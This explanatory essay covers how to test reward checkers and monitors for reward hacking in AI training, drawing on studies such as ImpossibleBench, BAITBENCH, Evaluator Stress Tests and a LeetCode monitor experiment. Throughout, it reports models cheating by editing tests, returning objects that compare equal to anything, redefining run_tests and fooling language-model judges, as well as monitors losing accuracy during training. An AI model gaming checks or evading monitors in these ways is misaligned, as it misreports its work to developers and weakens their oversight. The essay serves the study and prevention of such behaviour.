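The tester should also include correct outputs, because a checker that rejects everything has no false accepts. In Ray's tests, a standard validator for structured data rejected all 80 wrong cases, but only because it couldn't parse any of them.

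### What a clean result establishes

Suppose a check accepts a fraction p of some kind of wrong output. If n trials are independent, the probability that none of them is a false accept is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives an upper bound on p with 95 per cent confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If a check makes no false accepts in 300 trials, the upper bound on its false-accept rate is 1 per cent. Lowering the bound to 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 trials with no false accepts. A single false accept in 300 trials raises the bound from 1 to about 1.6 per cent. If the 300 trials are split equally among five classes of error, each class has only 60, and finding no false accepts in a class bounds its rate at about 5 per cent. The formula applies only to independent trials, so 300 mutations of the same ten problems give weaker evidence.

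The bound applies only to the distribution of errors that the tester sampled. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains*, built a checker that compares a model's program with existing scientific software. After they adjusted its tolerances, it accepted none of 28,808 wrong outputs, which would put the bound at 0.01 per cent. When they then froze the checker and tried new kinds of mutation, it accepted 3 of 800, a rate about 36 times the bound. In a smaller sample labelled by human reviewers, it accepted 2 of 100 wrong outputs.

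Part of the difference arose because Li and colleagues had used the first set to adjust the checker. A tester should therefore hold back some classes of error until the checker is final. Training will still produce errors that nobody thought to include.

### Searching for exploits

The tester can find such errors by optimising against the check. If 1 per cent of a model's samples on some problem are wrong but pass, 100 samples have a 63 per cent chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of containing at least one. A training run can draw that many samples in a single step.

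Best-of-n sampling is the simplest search because it needs no training. The tester samples n answers, selects the one the check scores highest, and scores it again with a stronger measure not used in the selection, such as a physicist's grade. Repeating this with larger n shows whether the two scores keep rising together.

With a pass/fail check, the hardest problems are the most informative. If 30 per cent of a model's answers to a problem are right and another 1 per cent are wrong but pass, about 97 per cent of its passing answers are right, however many it samples. On a problem the model never solves, every passing answer is a false accept. Averaging over all problems could hide this.

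*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) used a language model as the attacker and gave it one attempt at each task. The attacker found wrong solutions that passed for 23 of 100 tasks sampled from SWE-bench Pro V2, a set of software repair tasks, but for only 2 of 62 in Terminal-Bench 4.1. Checkers for science tasks mostly withstood the attacks, but mutating the reference outputs exposed gaps that the attacks had missed, so such attacks don't replace mutation testing.

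A short training run can find exploits that neither method would. The checker in *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for agents, relied partly on a language-model judge. During reinforcement learning, the agent learned to put strings resembling increasingly complex code into its actions, which caused the judge to accept them. Adding a style check stopped this. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) repeats such repairs in a loop and confirms after each one that legitimate solutions still pass.

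### When the two scores part

During a trial run, the tester should score the same outputs with the check and with the held-out measure. Suppose 5 per cent of 400 outputs pass the check and fail the held-out measure, and none do the reverse. The gap of 5 points has a standard error of about 1.1 points. If the tester instead scored a separate set of 400 outputs with each measure, with pass rates near 50 per cent, the standard error would be about 3.5 points, so a gap of 5 points could easily be due to chance.

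A constant gap between the proxy score and the held-out score means that false accepts aren't spreading. The tester should look for the point where the held-out score levels off while the proxy score keeps rising. If the held-out measure is accurate and the proxy doesn't reject correct outputs, all gains in the proxy score after that point are false accepts. The tester should also read some of the outputs on which the two measures disagree, since the held-out measure may be wrong.

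A short training run that shows no exploitation may have ended too early. In the PRIME experiment, the model could predict the checker's verdicts long before it often exploited the checker, so it helps to also ask the model to predict those verdicts during a short run.

The held-out measure also stops being independent once the designer uses it to choose between checkpoints. Suppose 20 checkpoints all have a true accuracy of 50 per cent and the designer scores each on a fresh set of 200 problems. The best score will average nearly 57 per cent by chance. If the measure also has systematic errors, selecting on it favours checkpoints that exploit them. A final estimate needs another measure that has influenced neither training nor selection.

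A measure can become less accurate even when nobody has optimised against it. In *held out monitors sometimes degrade even when not trained*, training against a language-model monitor sometimes made a separate deception detector less accurate, and the reverse also happened. Held-out measures can also disagree, as the two judges in *Physics-R1* did. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) found that held-out programming tests added little to a language-model judge when the hacking was unambiguous.

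### Tasks that only an exploit can pass

On an ordinary task, someone has to inspect a passing output to learn whether it is an exploit. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoided this by altering programming tasks so that no correct solution can pass. In the "one-off" version, a language model changed one expected value in the tests, for example from f(2) = 4 to f(2) = 5. In the "conflicting" version, it kept the original test and added one that contradicts it.

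Zhong and colleagues instructed the models to follow the written specification, and to stop and report any test that contradicted it, so every pass counts as cheating. The benchmark has 103 algorithmic problems from LiveCodeBench and 349 software repairs from SWE-bench, each in both versions. For each software repair, the researchers ran the known correct repair and an empty change against the altered tests, and discarded the task if either passed.

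GPT-5 cheated on 76 per cent of the one-off software repairs and 54 per cent of the conflicting ones, but on only 2.9 per cent of the one-off algorithmic problems. Some models edited the tests. Others returned an object that compares equal to anything, or counted calls to a function so it could give different answers to the same input.

The rates depended heavily on the conditions:

| Change | Model | Before | After |
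|---|---|---|---|
| Strict instead of loose instructions (conflicting, algorithmic) | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Option to stop and ask for human help (conflicting, repairs) | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
| The same option | o3 | 49% | 12% |
| Several submissions with feedback (conflicting, repairs) | Average of all models | 33% | 38% |

Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero, but the models then solved fewer of the original tasks.

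A high rate may also partly reflect confusion about which instruction matters more. One model defended its code as "backward compatibility" because the tests still expected the old behaviour. The altered tests can also be faulty. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) excluded 54 of 348 one-off repairs and 66 of 348 conflicting ones because the altered test files did not work properly.

*BAITBENCH* (2026) uses machine learning tasks with both an honest solution and a planted shortcut, which makes them closer to most training problems. The seven models took the shortcut between 20.8 and 76.1 per cent of the time, and a rule about valid methods lowered the average by only 6 percentage points. The drawback is that the benchmark relies on language-model judges to determine what counts as a hack.

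*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) found that hacking on five ordinary benchmarks generally increased from one model release to the next until GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. The paper limits this finding to the tasks and models it studied, because hacking rates depend on which exploits the tasks offer.

A physics version of the test could store a false reference answer, such as 23.7 m/s for the sliding block. The false answer should not be 7.0 or 14.0, which a solver could reach by getting a factor wrong. A model could then pass only by finding the stored answer, listing many numbers or misleading a judge. The test would not detect honest mistakes that pass, which are the main weakness of a unit check.

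### Perturbing outputs during training

During training, the designer can test whether higher rewards come from better content or only from a different form. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) introduced the Evaluator Stress Test, which makes controlled changes to an output and scores it again. Some changes affect only features that shouldn't matter, such as formatting, while others affect the content. A separate audit confirms that the changes have the intended effect on meaning.

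The dense reward in *Physics-R1* would fail such a test, because adding a unit and a fraction to a wrong answer raises the reward without improving the physics. If a model's average reward rises during training mostly through changes like these, the model is learning the form of a good answer rather than the physics.

Shihab and colleagues tested the method on 2,156 episodes from 15 reinforcement learning environments and on 1,200 language-model outputs, all with human labels:

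| Setting | Flags that were correct (precision) | Hacks that were flagged (recall) |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning environments | 78.4% | 81.7% |
| Language models | 74.2% | 78.6% |

They also report that warning signs appeared before quality declined, and that acting on them reduced hacking in the reinforcement learning environments by 54.6 per cent.

The precision would be much lower early in a run, when hacks are rare. If half of the labelled episodes were hacks, the figures would imply that the test flags about 22 per cent of honest episodes. At that rate, if only 1 per cent of episodes were hacks, fewer than 4 flags in 100 would be correct. A single flag would then be weak evidence of a hack, though a rising share of flags is still informative. The perturbations also have to suit the task, and the test can't detect an exploit that none of them affects.

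Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026), in *EST-PRM*, applied the idea to process reward models, which score each step of a solution. If a model averages the scores, adding m steps to a solution of k steps changes the average by

m/(k + m) × (average score of the added steps − average score of the original steps).

Adding two restatements that score 0.9 to four steps that average 0.6 raises the average to 0.7. Padding like this raised the score Qwen2.5-Math-PRM gave by more than 10 per cent on 47.6 per cent of the solutions. The perturbations also need checking, because reviewers judged 11.3 per cent of the solutions with reordered steps to be invalid.

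### Acting on a monitor

A December 2025 experiment compared ways to stop reward hacking during training. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on medium and hard LeetCode programming problems for 200 steps, with 256 outputs per step. They ran each main setting with three random seeds. The checker called a function named run_tests, and a solution could replace the real tests by defining its own function with that name. The prompt included the function's name but didn't describe the loophole.

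The untrained model exploited the loophole, or tried to, in 0.09 per cent of its outputs. At that rate, a sample of 300 outputs has a 76 per cent chance of containing no examples, but training produces one about every four steps. Without intervention, the model learned the exploit in every run within about 80 to 100 steps. The trained models used it on 79 per cent of the evaluation problems, and on another 14 per cent they replaced the tests even though their solutions were correct.

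The researchers used monitors to flag suspicious outputs. They either subtracted a penalty equal to the reward for a correct solution or removed the flagged outputs from the update, which they called screening. With a perfect monitor, the penalty kept hacking near zero and screening kept it at 0.9 per cent. Both methods also produced models that programmed better than those trained without the loophole, which the researchers didn't expect.

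Imperfect monitors worked better with penalties than with screening. Across all the monitors, hacking exceeded 20 per cent in four screening runs and one penalty run. Screening removed the successful hacks but kept correct solutions that also replaced the tests, so test replacement could still become more common during training.

A monitor's overall accuracy was a poor predictor of how well it prevented hacking. A probe that read the model's internal activity was about 80 per cent accurate during training, yet penalising the outputs it flagged kept hacking at zero. A language-model judge was only about 50 per cent accurate. Penalising the outputs it flagged still gave protection because it caught roughly 85 to 95 per cent of hacks, but its false alarms made the models worse at programming. Inoculation prompting, which invites the model to hack during training and removes the invitation afterwards,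 gave modest protection that varied widely between runs.

One failed run used a monitor with 90 per cent accuracy. A correct solution earned 3 points and correct formatting earned 0.5. A hack earned 0.5 points if the monitor caught it and 3.5 if the monitor missed it, so the average hack earned 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8 points, more than the 0.5 for an honest wrong answer. Ignoring false alarms, the penalty for a caught hack had to exceed 3.33 points, instead of 3, for hacking to earn less than an honest wrong answer.

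The monitor can become another proxy for the model to exploit. In runs that ended in hacking, the learned monitors' accuracy fell by about 16 points during training. In one of these runs, the model's answers grew unusually long, and the judge was less accurate on long answers. Too few runs ended in hacking to establish that the model had learned to evade the monitors.

The experiment covers one small model and one loophole that the researchers already knew about, so it can't show how well the monitors would catch an unfamiliar exploit. A designer who had read the code could have closed this loophole by defining run_tests after loading the model's solution, so that the solution could not replace it.
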